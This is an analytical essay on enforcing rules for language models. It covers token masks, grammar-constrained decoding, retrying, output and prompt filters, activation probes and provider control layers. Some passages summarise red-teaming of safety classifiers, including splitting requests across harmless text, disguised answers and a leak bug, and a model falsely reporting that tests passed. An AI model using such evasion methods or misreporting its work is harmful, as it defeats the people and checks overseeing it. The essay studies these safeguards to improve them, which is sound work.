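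If the files are on another machine, the service that holds them can itself refuse to delete them. The tools in the retail version of τ²-bench work this way. For example, the tool for cancelling orders first checks that the order is still pending, and otherwise returns an error and changes nothing. When Reddy and colleagues added gates in front of some of these tools, the success rate didn't improve (it went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance), because the tools already enforced the rules. They recommend skipping such duplicate gates or putting the policy into the tool.

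A file service can do the same by refusing deletions from the agent's account, or by holding them until a person confirms. This works only if the agent has its own account, because the service can't distinguish the developer from an agent using the developer's login. The refusal doesn't depend on which harness or model sent the request. It would also stop deletions by a tool on the provider's servers whose calls never pass through the customer's harness, since the deletion request still has to reach the file service.

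## Limits on the next token during generation

A token mask prevents the model from writing forbidden tokens, whereas a file service refuses a deletion after the model has requested it and a gateway blocks text the model has already written. The sceptics' third premise is right for this kind of enforcement, because a mask has to act inside the generation loop.

Let *p*(*t*) be the probability of token *t* at some step, and *V* the set of tokens that the rule allows there. The masked probability is

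$$q(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(t)}{\sum_{s \in V} p(s)} & \text{if } t \in V \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The division makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. In the toy vocabulary from earlier, three tokens had probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If a rule forbids the first, the other two rise to 73% and 27%. In practice, code such as the sample processor from vLLM sets the raw scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero no matter how high the original scores were.

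Some model APIs also accept token biases, which are numbers added to the scores of specific tokens. A bias of −5 on the leading token in the toy example cuts its probability from 67% to about 1.3%. The token will still appear occasionally, so an ordinary bias influences the reply rather than enforcing a rule.

### From a schema to a set of allowed tokens

The developer describes the form of the whole reply, and software works out the mask of allowed tokens for each step. For JSON, the description is usually a schema, which lists the fields and the type of value each one holds. A schema for the build-folder task might require two fields, `folder_deleted` and `tests_passed`, each either true or false. The server compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every acceptable text.

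Ignoring optional spaces, the reply must then start with an opening brace, so the mask allows only tokens that fit that start. After the first field name and its colon, only `true`, `false` or the beginning of one of them can follow. After the second value, only the closing brace can follow. The mask also blocks the end token until the closing brace has been generated.

A halting monitor has trouble enforcing valid JSON because half a JSON object isn't valid. A mask avoids this problem by applying a weaker test to partial text. It allows any beginning that could still become a valid object, and it keeps the model from stopping before the object is complete.

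To find the allowed tokens, the server has to track the reply's position in the grammar. For simple patterns, it can use a finite-state machine, as *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes. The machine lists the tokens allowed in each state and the state each token leads to. Nested JSON needs a parser as well, because the server has to track which brackets are still open.

The model's tokens rarely match the pieces of the grammar. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small formal language in which the operators `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor` can follow an opening bracket. If the model writes "b" and then "v", the parser doesn't advance, because the operator is incomplete. But the state of the lexer, which assembles characters into words, already shows that only those three operators remain possible. The next token must therefore start with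 "a", "l" or "o".

Working out which tokens a grammar allows next takes time when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) reports that some earlier methods added more than a second to every token, and others needed more than 30 minutes to prepare a lookup table for each grammar. The paper's method prepares a grammar 17.71 times faster than existing approaches and still adds little time per token. Faster preparation matters most when the grammar changes often, for instance when a program writes a new one for every task.

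### Valid replies that the model would rarely write

A mask checks whether a token can still lead to a valid reply, but not how likely the model is to produce one from there. Suppose a schema requires dates in the form 2026-10-07, but the model usually writes them as 07/10/2026. Assume that every character is a token. The model gives "0" a probability of 0.9 and "2" a probability of 0.1. The mask allows both, since a four-digit year can start with either. Without a mask, replies starting with "0" would be valid only 1% of the time, and those starting with "2" would be valid 90% of the time.

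Among the valid replies that the unmasked model writes, the share that begins with A is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.009}{0.099} \approx 9\%$$

With the mask, the reply still begins with A 90% of the time. After "07", the model gives most of its probability to a slash, but the mask forbids it, so the server draws another digit. The reply may end up as "0710-20-26", which matches a pattern of four, two and two digits but isn't a date.

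Park, Wang and colleagues showed in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) that masking can distort the model's distribution. They compare the masked output with the distribution the model would have if its invalid replies were discarded. Özgü and colleagues adapt a small example from that work, in which a grammar accepts five-digit strings of zeros and ones, but a string that starts with 0 must be 00000, so 17 strings are valid. A model that finds all strings equally likely should write 00000 in one of every 17 replies, but with a mask it does so in half of them. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) contains a proof that servers which combine masks with speculative decoding also sample from the distorted distribution.

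In principle the correction is simple. Let *c*(*t*) be the probability that the model, left to itself, would go on from token *t* to a valid reply. The server should draw allowed tokens in proportion to

$$p(t) \times c(t)$$

For the date, this gives 0.009 for A and 0.09 for B, which is the right ratio. But computing *c*(*t*) exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, and there are far too many of them except for some simple kinds of grammar.

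Park and colleagues estimated it by repeated sampling. Their method, ASAp, removes the probability of each dead end exposed by an invalid attempt from later estimates. They report that the model often assigns a higher probability to ASAp's replies than to those from plain masking. But ASAp is slow, and took up to 20 times as long as masking in tests by Özgü and colleagues. A different sampling method, from *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), also proved much slower than Özgü and colleagues' own method.

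Özgü and colleagues do the heavy computation before generation. For each grammar, they collect 1,000 replies that the model writes without a mask and label each one by whether it parses. They then train a small model, SHIM, to estimate *c*(*t*) from the candidate token and the states of the parser and lexer. During generation, SHIM only changes the relative weight of tokens that the mask already allows, so the output is still guaranteed to follow the format. It doesn't need access to the model's weights. On average, its full versions came four to five times closer to the undistorted distribution than masking did, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions, and every version took at most 1.25 times as long as masking.

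Researchers use closeness to the model's own distribution as a stand-in for quality because, according to *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), there is usually no way to measure how useful a reply will be while the model is still writing it. However, a reply can be very likely under the model's distribution and still be wrong.

*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model to do well under a given grammar. With a mask applied and the most likely allowed token chosen at each step, training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes. It added no overhead during generation. Training requires access to the model's weights, so customers of a hosted model can't do it without the provider.

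### Coverage, speed and answer quality

A mask guarantees only the parts of a schema that the server can compile. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) used 10,000 real-world schemas to compare six systems, including OpenAI's, Google's Gemini and the open-source libraries XGrammar and Outlines, on the kinds of constraint they cover, their speed and the quality of their replies. It found gaps in the existing systems. Several of them have changed considerably since January 2025, so developers should test the schemas their application uses.

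Speed and coverage are poor measures of whether the values in the fields are right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores the accuracy of the values as well as compliance with the schema. It does so partly because earlier research found that strict formats can make models reason less well. *Thinking Before Constraining* cites three studies in which models did worse on certain tasks under such formats.

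One plausible cause is that a bare schema leaves the model no room to reason before it answers. If the schema permits only an integer, for example, the model has to give its answer immediately. The JSON prompt in *Constrained Decoding* (2026), a study of whether such limits help or harm, puts a `reason` field before the `answer` field so that the model writes its reasoning first.

The order of the fields then matters. OpenAI's models write fields in the order of the schema, while Claude writes required fields first and optional ones afterwards. An optional `reason` would therefore come after a required `answer`, too late to help with the answer. Anthropic also warns that a field for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal. It recommends leaving that reasoning to Claude's separate thinking text, which the grammar doesn't constrain.

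On a self-hosted server, a developer can apply a grammar to only part of the reply. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* describes formats in which the model writes ordinary text until a chosen trigger appears, then has to follow the grammar.

### What hosted models accept by request

Customers can't load code into a provider's generation loop, but they can send a description of the allowed text with each request, and the provider's server builds the mask from it.

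OpenAI's *Structured outputs* describes these limits for replies, and its *Function calling* describes them for tool calls, where a "strict" setting applies a schema to the inputs. Developers can also define a custom tool and restrict its input with a regular expression or a grammar in the Lark format. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* lists such grammars among GPT-5's new features. Anthropic offers schemas for replies (*Structured outputs*) and for tool inputs (*Strict tool use*), but its ready-made toolsets for operating a computer or a browser don't accept the strict setting. Google offers both features for the Claude models on its cloud, according to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*.

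| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Customer's own grammar for a tool's input | Yes | Only patterns for individual text fields |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | No |
| Recursive schemas, such as a menu within a menu | Yes | No |
| Optional fields | No, but a field can hold "null" | Up to 24 per request |
| Limits on size | 5,000 fields and 10 levels of nesting | 180 seconds to compile the grammar |

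Anthropic says each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar. If the doublings compound, ten optional fields make that part about a thousand times as large. The first request with a new schema is therefore slower, and Anthropic keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use.

Developers have to use their own code to enforce any rule the schema language leaves out. For example, Anthropic's server can't build into the mask a requirement that a number be at least 18. Anthropic's Python library can adapt the schema to what the server supports, then validate the finished reply inside the developer's program. So even for a rule about format, part of the enforcement may happen outside the inference layer.

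The guarantee also has exceptions:

- **Refusals.** If the model declines a request for safety reasons, the refusal may not follow the schema. Both providers mark such replies so that a program can recognise them.
- **Truncation.** A mask ensures that the object can still be completed, but the reply may reach its length limit first. One of OpenAI's content filters can also halt a reply partway through, and so can a stop string that the developer set.
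- **Capital letters.** Where a schema lists the permitted values, Claude may return one with different capitals, such as "Conversation Topic 3" for "Conversation topic 3". Anthropic gives no error or other signal when this happens.
- **Silent fallback.** In OpenAI's newer interface, a tool definition that doesn't mention the strict setting gets it only if OpenAI can convert the schema. Otherwise the tool runs without the guarantee, and only a field in the response shows this. If the developer asks for strict mode explicitly, OpenAI rejects an unsuitable schema, so the request fails closed.

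OpenAI and Anthropic both use the prompt as well as a mask to control format. OpenAI's older JSON mode guarantees valid JSON but no particular fields. If nothing in the prompt asks for JSON, the model may produce blank space until it reaches the length limit. The mask permits this because JSON allows blank space between its parts. OpenAI now rejects JSON mode requests unless the word "JSON" appears somewhere in the conversation. Anthropic adds its own format instructions to the system prompt whenever a customer uses a schema.

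### Plugins inside the loop

On a self-hosted server, plugins such as the vLLM logits processors described earlier can supply the mask. vLLM automatically loads a processor at every start if an installed package registers it under the right name.

The sceptics go wrong when they treat the mask's place in the inference layer as a reason why a plugin can't supply it.

Such processors are not unique to vLLM. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* describes a common interface for them in Dynamo, the company's software for running models. The interface is meant to work with three different servers. One sample processor forces the model to output a given sequence of tokens and then stop, so the model has no influence on the wording while that plugin is active.

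A logits processor enforces a rule on everyone only if the operator writes it to apply to every request. In vLLM's example, each request names the single token that the processor should allow, and the processor doesn't restrict requests without this argument. That works well for a developer who wants a particular format, but a user who wants to avoid the rule could leave the argument out.

### Rejecting and retrying from outside

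A program without access to the generation loop can still get valid replies by checking each one and asking again when it fails. Let *p* now stand for the probability that a reply is valid, and suppose that attempts are independent. The program always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it is then back where it started. The expected number of attempts *E* therefore satisfies

$$E = 1 + (1 - p)E, \quad \text{so} \quad E = \frac{1}{p}$$

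*From Associations to Activations* reports first-attempt rates of 62.3% to 96.9%. At those rates, the formula gives an average of 1.6 to 1.03 attempts, so retrying adds little time. In the date example, only 9.9% of replies are valid, so the program needs about ten attempts on average. If each reply is 600 tokens long and the model generates 60 tokens a second, getting a valid reply takes about 100 seconds instead of 10.

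The extra attempts give each opening its correct share of the accepted replies. The program discards 99% of the replies that begin with A and only 10% of those that begin with B, so A begins 9% of the accepted replies, as it should. Plain rejection from outside the inference layer therefore produces the undistorted distribution that SHIM and ASAp are designed to approximate from inside it.

With a validity rate of 9.9%, a request needs about ten attempts on average, but about 35% of requests still have no valid reply after ten. The rate also differs between prompts, which raises the average number of attempts. If it is 100% for half of the prompts and 50% for the rest, dividing 1 by the average rate of 75% gives 1.33 attempts, but the true average is 1.5. The older Mistral model in that study, which kept failing on the same items, is a more extreme case. If the temperature is so low that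 the server nearly always picks the most likely token, a retry with the same prompt will mostly repeat the same mistake. Sending the parser's error message with the retry may help, but the accepted replies then no longer follow the original distribution.

Özgü and colleagues object that rejecting invalid replies within a fixed number of attempts does not guarantee compliance. That is true if the goal is to get a valid reply from the model, but the fixed fallback message described earlier is enough if the goal is only to block invalid replies.

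A program outside the generation loop could reproduce a mask exactly if the provider lets a request supply the beginning of the reply. The program would request one token at a time and draw again whenever the token is forbidden, so a 600-token reply would take at least 600 requests. The main advantage of working inside the generation loop is that it makes the same operation efficient enough to use.

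Retrying is easier when the format is simple and the model nearly always follows it, and it works with any provider. A mask is better for complicated formats, weaker models and applications that can't wait for a second attempt. The providers' guarantees have exceptions, so a program that uses a mask should still parse the reply before acting on it.

### Masks and the other three rules

Masks suit the JSON rule because a grammar can describe every acceptable reply. They work less well for secret keys. A pattern for "any text that doesn't contain a key" usually relies on lookahead, which Anthropic's patterns and OpenAI's grammars both exclude. The operator of a self-hosted server could write such a mask, but if it forbids only complete keys, it blocks only the last character. If the key has 40 characters and the reply is streamed, the reader would already have the first 39. A gateway that holds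 back the last 39 characters of the stream would release none of the key. The operator could instead forbid the opening "KEY-", but then the model couldn't explain to anyone what a key looks like.

For the deletion rule, a schema can restrict what the model can request. If a tool for clearing folders accepts only "build" or "dist" as its input, the model can't use it to delete anything else. The schema doesn't establish that the developer approved the deletion, and it doesn't affect a separate tool that runs shell commands. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), which extends masks to models that don't write from left to right, warns of tool calls that are correct in form but malicious. A pattern can also accept more than its author realises. For example, OpenAI's sample pattern for timestamps accepts "August 99th 2025 at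 10AM".

A grammar can't enforce the rule about tests because it constrains only the form of a reply, not its truth. When the model reaches `tests_passed` in the schema above, the mask allows both `true` and `false`, since either gives valid JSON. The server samples one according to the model's probabilities, whether or not any tests ran. OpenAI acknowledges that structured replies can still contain mistakes, and that a model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema.

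A poorly designed schema can force a misleading reply. If no tests ran but the mask permits only `true` or `false`, `true` is inaccurate and `false` suggests that the tests failed. The field needs a third value, such as "not run".

With the mask, the harness does not have to recognise every wording of the claim. The schema puts the claim in a known field with three possible values, and a few lines of code can compare it with the log of test commands. But if the schema also has a free-text summary, the model can still make the false claim there.

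The harness can also use its log to decide which values the mask allows. If the log is empty when the harness requests the final report, the schema can list "not run" as the only permitted value for the test result, so the model can't claim anything else in that field. With Anthropic, changing the schema makes Claude reprocess the earlier conversation instead of reusing the cached version, which takes time and costs money. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in tool inputs that their code already has. Applying that advice to the report is simpler, because the harness can leave the field out of the schema and write in the test result itself.

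## Judging meaning: whether a check needs the model's internals

The harness's log can show whether tests ran, but not whether a reply contains dangerous instructions, an insult or bad medical advice. Checking for those requires judging what the text means. The sceptics' claim looks most plausible here, because the model has already processed the meaning of the conversation to continue it, while a gateway has only the words.

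### Proofs that some filters must fail

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) express this intuition mathematically in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They consider a powerful, untrusted model with one filter on its inputs and another on its outputs. Neither filter can inspect the model's weights or activations.

Their main theorem is about the filter on prompts. For any source of harmless prompts that produces enough different ones, there is a model and a source of adversarial prompts that make that model produce harmful replies. No filter much faster than the model can tell these adversarial prompts from the harmless ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working at once.

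If the model cooperates with the attacker, for example through a shared secret key, the result needs only a weaker assumption. It then covers every filter that runs in polynomial time, the standard formal definition of practical computation, including filters slower than the model.

The theorem on output filters also covers filters that run for longer than the model. For every model, there is a second model of similar speed whose replies are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can tell from the first model's replies. This proof also assumes time-lock puzzles. It applies only where harm is hard to recognise, and Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to determine. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients.

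They prove a similar limit for filters that rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it. They conclude from these results that filters can't make a model safe without access to its internals.

### From some models to every rule

The theorem on prompts shows that there is a model on which every fast outside filter fails. To support the sceptics, it would have to show that every outside filter fails on every model and for every rule. Ball and colleagues designed their model specifically for the proof, and they admit that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that weaknesses which looked artificial on paper have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That is a good reason not to trust a prompt filter completely, but it doesn't show how often prompt filters fail on the models in use today.

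The condition on speed limits how much computation the filter does, not where it runs. A gateway can use a guard as large as the model it checks and let it reason for just as long. Ball and colleagues object that someone with such a guard could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would still have to make sure the guard itself was safe. These are fair points about cost and trust, but a company might reasonably prefer one provider's model for writing code and another's for checking the result.

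The theorem on prompts also requires the filter to accept nearly all harmless prompts. A bank can avoid judging meaning altogether by limiting its chat to answers from an approved list, but this makes the chat much less useful.

The theorems don't affect rules about fixed strings and formats, because a pattern or a parser can check those exactly. They describe a real difficulty for the broader rule "nobody may learn the secret key from a reply", because a model could encode the key in ordinary-looking sentences that only an accomplice can decode.

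The theorems also do not show that a check with access to the internals would succeed. Ball and colleagues describe current models as largely uninterpretable, and the activations help only someone who knows which patterns in them indicate harm.

### Training leaves every reply possible

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, combine the argument about filters with one about training. Companies train models to avoid harmful replies, but common training methods only make such replies less likely. If *P* is the original model's probability of giving reply *y* to prompt *x*, and *P′* is the probability after training, then

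$$P(y \mid x) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P'(y \mid x) > 0$$

The formula for token probabilities given earlier shows why. The term *e*<sup>*z*/*T*</sup> is positive for every finite score *z*, so training can make a token's probability very low but, unlike a token mask, cannot make it zero. A server may also drop very unlikely tokens before drawing the next one, but it does so whether or not they break a rule.

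Dutt and colleagues then argue that if a filter can query such a model only a limited number of times per prompt, harmful replies will get through at some minimum rate above zero. They only sketch the proofs. The argument applies at most to filters that have to pass on one of the model's replies, so it doesn't limit a gateway that can send a fixed message instead.

They also tested a filter that collected several replies to each prompt and passed on the one with the lowest keyword-based risk score. With a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, 42% of the replies passed on were harmful when the filter had one reply per prompt, 28% when it had 16, and 26% when it had 64. For a model with 120 billion parameters, the figures were 24%, 12% and 9%.

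This plateau probably reflects a weak filter more than a general limit. If each reply had an independent 42% chance of being harmful, all 16 would be harmful less than once in a million prompts, so a filter that recognised harm would nearly always find a safe reply. Either the model gave harmful replies to the same prompts every time, or the keyword score missed harmful replies. Dutt and colleagues found that many of the harmful replies that got through presented their content as educational, which keywords handle badly. Keywords also determined which replies counted as harmful.

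The experiment doesn't test whether access to the internals would help. One filter is called "white-box-inspired", but it only adjusts the keyword score for the reply's length and signs of confidence, without reading weights or activations. It did slightly worse than the plain keyword filter.

### Training, steering and probes

Providers usually influence what a model says through training, which works fairly well on straightforward requests. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) gave 15 open models 410 harmful prompts from existing test sets. The models refused between 48% and 83% of them. On harmful requests with misleading wording, the typical model refused only 32%.

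Those figures understate the effect of training because the researchers detected refusals by looking for set phrases. An audit of 135 harmful requests counted as answered found that only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers, or refusals phrased differently.

Training does much less against people who are trying to defeat it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared several defences on a sample of prompts from paid attackers. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and a model with it to about 14%. Adding a separate classifier on the prompt cut the rate to 2%, and adding a second on the reply cut it to 0.5%.

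Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, by adding or removing a pattern associated with some behaviour. It can be powerful. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a single pattern stopped a model from refusing requests. But steering, like training, only shifts the next-token scores that go into the final formula. That formula leaves every token possible, so steering influences a reply without enforcing a rule.

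Steering can also fail. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of false answers, reports a figure of 0% for steering on each of five small, older models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 XL. The researchers could detect some errors from the activations but couldn't correct them by steering.

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and leaves them unchanged. In the simplest kind, each activation has a learned weight, and the probe adds up the weighted values. If *a<sub>t</sub>* is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, the estimated probability of harm is

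$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a_t + b)}}$$

A probe only produces this number. As with a guard model's verdict, the server has to act on the number to enforce a rule, by stopping the reply or holding back the text.

The great advantage of a probe is that it adds little computation, since the model has to compute the activations anyway. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) ran in under a millisecond, while generation typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. Both probes and the streaming guards described earlier can stop a reply early. The paper presents this as an advantage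 of probes over outside guards because it assumes that outside guards must wait for the complete text.

### Anthropic's classifiers are mostly outside the model

Sharma and colleagues developed constitutional classifiers to stop a model from helping with weapons of mass destruction. They started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Language models wrote example prompts and replies for each kind, then translated and paraphrased them and added known styles of attack. Sharma and colleagues used this material to train two more language models as classifiers. One checks the prompt, and the other estimates the harm of the reply again after every token the model writes. If the estimate passes a threshold, the server stops the reply.

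The provider runs both classifiers on its own servers, but they are separate from the model they protect and read only text. A customer with enough data and computing power could therefore put the same design in a gateway. The provider does have practical advantages, because it can stop generation directly and apply the check to every customer.

The first version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Around 183 active testers spent more than an estimated 3,000 hours attacking it. To win the full prize, an attack had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. None of their 113 reports met this standard. One attack seemed to succeed, but only because a bug in the surrounding software let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the response.

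A later version, which Sharma and colleagues trained to block information on chemical weapons, was much more practical. It refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 sampled ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test with new attacks, it blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers could still get past this design by scattering a request across harmless material, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. They replaced the prompt classifier with an "exchange classifier" that reads the prompt and reply together. It still checked only text, and it cost 50% more than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce the cost, they had a smaller text classifier screen every exchange and pass about 10% of them to a larger one.

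Only the final system uses the model's internals. A probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate text classifier. The final score for these exchanges weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

| System | What it reads | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
| :- | :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
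| Old pair of classifiers | Text | 100 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Text | 150 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large classifier | Text | 27.8 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | Activations, then text | 3.5 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The probe clearly made the system cheaper. Whether it also made the system harder to defeat is less certain, because attackers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. If the true rate had been the same as for the exchange classifier, the expected number would have been about 1.75. Assuming that attackers find weaknesses independently, the chance of finding one or none would still be

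$$e^{-1.75}(1 + 1.75) \approx 48\%$$

So luck alone could easily explain the difference between these two systems. The improvement in false refusals is also smaller than the comparison Cunningham and colleagues make between their 0.05% and the 0.38% from 2025 suggests, because their own version of the old design refused only 0.073%. Both newer text-only systems also refused less than the one with the probe.

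According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also checks conversations in two stages. A fast classifier picks out those on dangerous topics, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines them. By their account, OpenAI too relies on classifiers around the model in addition to training.

### Google's probes for cyberattacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) presents probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations while it processes the prompt, but they don't check its replies. Google has since put similar probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

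The study compares the probes with ordinary text classifiers on the same prompts. For the text classifiers, the researchers asked a Gemini model whether each prompt was harmful. The table compares the probe they selected for further tests with the Gemini 2.5 Flash classifier.

| Type of prompt | Kind of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading text |
| :- | :- | -: | -: |
| Ordinary, short | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
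| Ordinary, very long | False alarm | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless question about security | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless conversation about security | False alarm | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Attack, short | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack, very long | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attack spread over a conversation | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack with a known jailbreak | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attack hidden in a newly written story | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

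The probe was better at telling security questions from attacks and at spotting known jailbreaks. The text classifier missed half as many attacks as the probe when the attacks were new or unfolded gradually. On an overall error score that weights false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, Flash scored 2.04% and the probe 2.64%. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

Using the probe for the clear cases and Flash for the uncertain 8% gave a lower error than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

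Kramár and colleagues also found that a probe can fail badly on prompts unlike its training data. A simple probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code barely changed the average. Their better designs look for the highest-scoring stretch of text instead. Even so, they say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

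### Whether activations improve the judgement

A probe on the protected model could be worth having even if it is no more accurate than a text classifier, as long as it makes different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from their attackers. Their probe did better than the smaller of two text classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, although it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers. The probe's scores also agreed with the larger classifier's less than the smaller classifier's did, which suggests that the activations add some information. The researchers chose the weights for each combination using the test data, so the advantage may be somewhat smaller in practice.

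Mishra and colleagues made a stricter comparison. Any detector can catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts overall, so they adjusted each detector until it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. They then counted how many of the harmful prompts with misleading wording each detector caught. The figures are medians over the 15 models.

| Detector | What it reads | Harmful prompts caught |
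| :- | :- | -: |
| The model's own refusals | – | 32% |
| Simple probe | Activations at the end of the prompt | 32% |
| Simple text classifier, same training examples | Text | 33% |
| Small neural network as a probe | Activations at the end of the prompt | 36% |
| Small neural network on text, same training examples | Text | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model | Text | 40% |
| Latent Guard, an earlier probe design | Activations just before the reply | 44% |

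The activations at the end of the prompt offered no general advantage over the text, but they did help with one kind of disguise, a persuasive justification attached to a harmful request. In that case, the simple probe ranked prompts better than the matching text classifier on all 15 models, but it needed 2,000 training examples of each class.

Mishra and colleagues show that the probe behind the 44% in the last row mostly picks up whether the model is about to refuse, so that figure is weaker evidence for using the internals than it seems. When two models responded differently to the same prompt, each model's score just before the reply tended to follow whether that model refused. Such a probe catches some cases where the model comes close to refusing and then gives a partial answer. It offers little protection against an attack that fully overcomes the model's tendency to refuse, because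 the probe's score drops along with that tendency.

The researchers also tried a commercial service that reads the prompt and a written definition of harm, then returns a probability. It used only text and did better than both the probes and the models' refusals. All of these results come from simple probes and prompt checks on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so a probe that follows the whole reply might do better.

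*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) offers some evidence that a check needs the model's internals. It reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the replies from two kinds of attack, though most of the replies were harmful, while a probe on the model's activations could detect such attacks from a single token. But the paper's own analysis suggests that the probe responds to superficial features of the text rather than to the harm. If so, an attacker could avoid detection by changing those features.

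### Rules that a company writes for itself

Most of these detectors look for harm in general. A company usually also has its own rules, and a detector for those has to take the rule's wording into account. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested whether detectors do. In one example, a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company keeps it for 400. A guard model correctly flags this, but it also flags the case when the researchers replace the rule with an unrelated one or remove it.

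They call this failure rule blindness and found it in every guard model and probe they tested. It is unsurprising in guards like Llama Guard 3, which work from a fixed list of harms and never receive the customer's rule. But one guard that did receive the rule correctly named the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, and its verdict still barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct.

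The researchers' own probe had the same weakness, even though it had access to the model's activations. It beat all the guard models in their main comparison on regulatory cases like those in its training data. But its average score on types of data it hadn't seen was no better than that of a classifier that only counts words.

A model that reasoned step by step through the rule and the case before answering could take the rule into account. Any harness or gateway that holds back replies can use a capable model for this check. It is slower and more expensive than a probe, but it doesn't need access to the weights of the model that wrote the reply.

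### Rules about truth

For detecting false statements, the activations may be less useful than the model's confidence, which is a simpler signal. *Detection Without Correction* measures confidence by the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, and compares it with probes. In six of the seven models with more than 410 million parameters, confidence was better than the probe at detecting wrong answers. A gateway can use confidence too if the provider returns token probabilities with the reply. The probe's advantage is that it can give a warning before the model writes anything.

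At best, either signal shows that the model has low confidence, but a model can also have high confidence in something false. If it mistakes an old test report in the project folder for the result of a new run, it may state with high confidence that all tests passed.

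## Who controls each layer of a hosted model

Only the company that runs a model can attach a probe to its activations. Everyone else can work only with the inputs and outputs that company allows. When an office worker uses a hosted model, up to five parties help decide what it may do: the provider, a cloud company that resells the model, the administrators of the worker's organisation, the developer of the application, and the worker. Whether a plugin can enforce a rule therefore depends partly on which of these parties it belongs to.

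Let *P*, *O* and *D* be the sets of replies that the provider, the organisation and the developer each allow. If all three can only block, and their checks work, every reply that reaches the user belongs to

$$P \cap O \cap D$$

Any party can remove replies from this set, but none can restore a reply that another has removed. A developer can therefore enforce a stricter rule than the provider's without the provider's help, as long as there is somewhere to put the check, but needs the provider's consent for a looser one.

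### What the provider alone decides

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *Release notes* date both to 1 September 2026. Anthropic applies the safeguards and decides which customers may use which version. Customers cannot turn Fable into Mythos with a system prompt, schema or plugin, although an attacker may find a way past a safeguard.

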